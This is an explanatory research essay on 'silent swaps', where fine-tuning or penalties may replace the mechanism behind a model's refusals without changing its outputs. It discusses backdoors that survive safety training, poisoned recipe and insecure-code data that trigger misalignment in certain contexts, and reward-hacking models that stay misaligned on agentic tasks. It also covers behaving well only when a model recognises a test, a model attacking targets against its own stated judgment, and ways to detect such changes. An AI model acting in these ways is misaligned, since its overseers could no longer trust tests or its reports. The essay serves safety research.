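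Changing the strength λ of a weight penalty from one positive value to another can cause a silent swap only if the mechanisms differ slightly in how well they fit the training data. Suppose detecting harm gives each correct refusal a probability of 0.999, while detecting alarming words gives it 0.99. Their losses are about 0.001 and 0.010. If the harm detector's weight penalty is also 10 units larger before multiplying by λ, the two mechanisms have the same total loss at a λ of about 0.0009. Detecting harm has the lower total until λ passes that value, after which detecting alarming words does. A developer who looked only at the most probable answer would see a refusal to every test prompt in both cases.

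This example is hypothetical, but experiments show that training data can favour one behaviour over another. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. A tendency to cause harm only when fish are involved would fit all the recipes, whereas a general tendency to cause harm would fit the harmless ones badly. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to eight general questions. When the researchers moved the questions to a setting near the sea, some answers were misaligned, including 8.7% of those to a user who was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

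Dubiński and colleagues explain such results by dividing the effect of fine-tuning into a general change in behaviour and changes tied to particular contexts. Harmless data mainly reduce the general change. The team also cites Soligo and colleagues, who found separate internal representations for broad and narrow misalignment. This is good evidence that training pressures can determine where a behaviour appears, but weaker evidence about penalties, because the experiments changed the data.

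### Whether fine-tuning would tip the choice

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has mechanisms for many behaviours, which should make replacement harder. If the existing mechanism gives the right answer with high confidence, there is little gradient towards building another. In BERT, an established alternative also seemed to prevent grammatical attention from developing after researchers removed the penalty against it.

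*ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut which found that safety training persisted when developers later trained AI agents to be more helpful. However, a developer would also see persistent safe behaviour after a silent swap, so the finding does not show whether the same mechanism remained.

Research on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, gives similar evidence. Dubiński and colleagues recount that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models in 2024 with malicious backdoors that survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial examples. They also cite work by Théo Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch a model's language. The attention heads that the trigger activated overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language, so fine-tuning in that case connected a new trigger to an existing circuit.

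These results make it unlikely that a short fine-tuning run would replace everything involved in a refusal. A smaller change is more plausible. If detectors for harm, alarming words and tests all feed into one refusal circuit, fine-tuning might strengthen one detector's connection to it while weakening another's. The small additions that Jain and colleagues found in safety-trained models could have this effect, but their experiments do not show that they did.

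KL penalties favour small changes, but a silent swap hardly alters the output probabilities on the training prompts, so even a strong penalty could allow the swap while suppressing more visible changes. A penalty on distance from the original weights would discourage the swap more directly, as would short training with a low learning rate.

The best evidence for abrupt switches comes from small models, and many of the clearest cases involve the loss of an ability. For language models, the closest evidence is another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in the training data. They then asked the eight general questions either plainly or with an instruction to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles that code.

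| Model | Plain questions, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The percentages are shares of misaligned answers. In the Python format, average misalignment rose steadily with the proportion of insecure code. On some questions, however, it appeared abruptly once that proportion passed a threshold, and on others it peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell. The researchers trained six models at each of three mixtures to check that the peaks were not noise. But they tested a limited number of mixtures, so a steep but gradual rise could look like a jump. They also did not measure the mechanisms that produced the answers.

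A silent swap can be gradual. Ordinary tests would still miss it if a model slowly came to rely on detecting tests instead of detecting harm. Abruptness matters because it limits what a developer can infer from similar models. If the change is gradual, a developer can learn something about one model by carefully studying another trained at a slightly different β_KL, but if it is abrupt, the two could rely on different mechanisms.

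General claims about how safety training works are also uncertain. Some accounts hold that it changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat these accounts as hypotheses about particular models and interventions, not as a settled explanation.

### What familiar tests miss

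The Python experiment shows how much a test can miss by leaving out one feature of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. This narrowed the gap between the two formats but did not close it. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and it scored about the same as the original model on a test of truthfulness. In the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions, compared with none of the original model's.

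In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found a larger gap with training closer to what a developer would use. They started with models that had learned during reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored, and that also misbehaved in other ways. They then trained these models on human preferences in chat-like conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools.

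This is the strongest evidence that chat tests can give a misleading picture of safety training. The training apparently suppressed the old behaviour in one setting but left it in place in another, so this is not evidence of a silent swap. The problem was also detectable, since the researchers found it by testing on agentic tasks.

The premise about testing is therefore safest when limited to inputs like those used in training. When two mechanisms do behave differently in some situation, it is hard in practice to find that situation among all possible prompts. In the Hitler experiment, even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character could bring the persona back. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone unfamiliar with the harmful training data would guess such triggers.

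### Ways to detect a swap

The simplest approach is to test the model on different kinds of inputs. A developer could move the same request from chat to an agentic task, copy the format of suspicious training data, or add and remove cues that the model is being tested. These tests work best when the developer knows the training data well. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest SURF, a tool that uses the structure of the training data to look for unintended behaviour.

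Intervening on internal features can test whether a mechanism contributes to a behaviour. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in activations and studied the effect of suppressing it. Repeating the same intervention before and after fine-tuning could provide evidence of a swap. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests both before and after fine-tuning, but suppressing its recognition of tests lowers the rate to 97% before and 60% after. Its refusals would have come to depend on recognizing that it is being tested, and an ordinary test would not detect the change.

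An unchanged refusal rate would be harder to interpret, because the intervention might have missed the relevant representation. Strong interventions can also damage a model. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, strong interventions at some layers made Qwen3-32B return empty responses, which a researcher could mistake for a meaningful change in behaviour. Suppressing random directions by the same amount would help rule out this error.

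Comparing the model's internals before and after training does not require guessing the trigger. Barez and colleagues discuss this approach as model diffing. One method, the crosscoder, learns a shared dictionary of features for both versions and identifies those that appeared or shifted. Heidari and colleagues' comparison of the Olmo models shows how this could narrow the search. After supervised fine-tuning, the direction for evaluation awareness had a cosine similarity of 0.72 or 0.83 to its pretrained version, while the similarity between later stages was at least 0.998. Supervised fine-tuning would therefore be the first stage to investigate.

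Such comparisons can produce long lists of changes, many unrelated to safety, as Chopra found when studying safety training. A researcher still has to disable or alter the changed features to learn whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

Developers could also ask the model what changed. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 publicly available fine-tuned versions of two open models. They measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's responses to 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, then asked each model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

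The researchers also trained adapters, small additional modules that help a model describe its own changes. Their new design processes the original model's activations and the changes from fine-tuning separately. For comparison, they trained ordinary classifiers, called probes, on the models' activations. The table shows the accuracy of the adapters and probes on models not used in training.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
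|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always the commonest training label | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking the models directly was worse than guessing. The new adapter had the highest accuracy in every column, but in new categories it beat always giving the most common label by only 7.9 points for Qwen and less than one point for Gemma. Giving the most common label often can also raise accuracy. On a measure that weights all labels equally, the probe sometimes did better than the adapter.

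These adapters would have a further problem with silent swaps, because Yoshida and colleagues trained them to report measured changes in behaviour. If the measured behaviour stayed the same, the correct label would be "unchanged", even if the mechanism had changed completely. To train an adapter to report swaps, researchers would need models whose mechanisms are known to have changed while their behaviour stayed the same.

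A model's reports may also differ from what guides its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked targets in situations where its answer to a direct question was that attacking would harm real people.

### Present evidence and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It claims that severe, undetected pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but for the context-dependent kind it claims only that the expected harm is low. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would be context-dependent. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more widespread than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

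Anthropic bases part of its case against pervasive misalignment on its experience with earlier models. That experience is reasonable evidence if similar training produces similar mechanisms, but it would be weaker evidence if a small change in training could replace one mechanism with another. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

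METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

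Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, although METR says that nothing was redacted and that the conclusions did not change. The reviewers did not test for silent swaps, and nothing in their assessment suggests that one has occurred. But limited capability becomes less reassuring as models improve, whereas evidence about the mechanisms behind good behaviour might still apply to more capable models.
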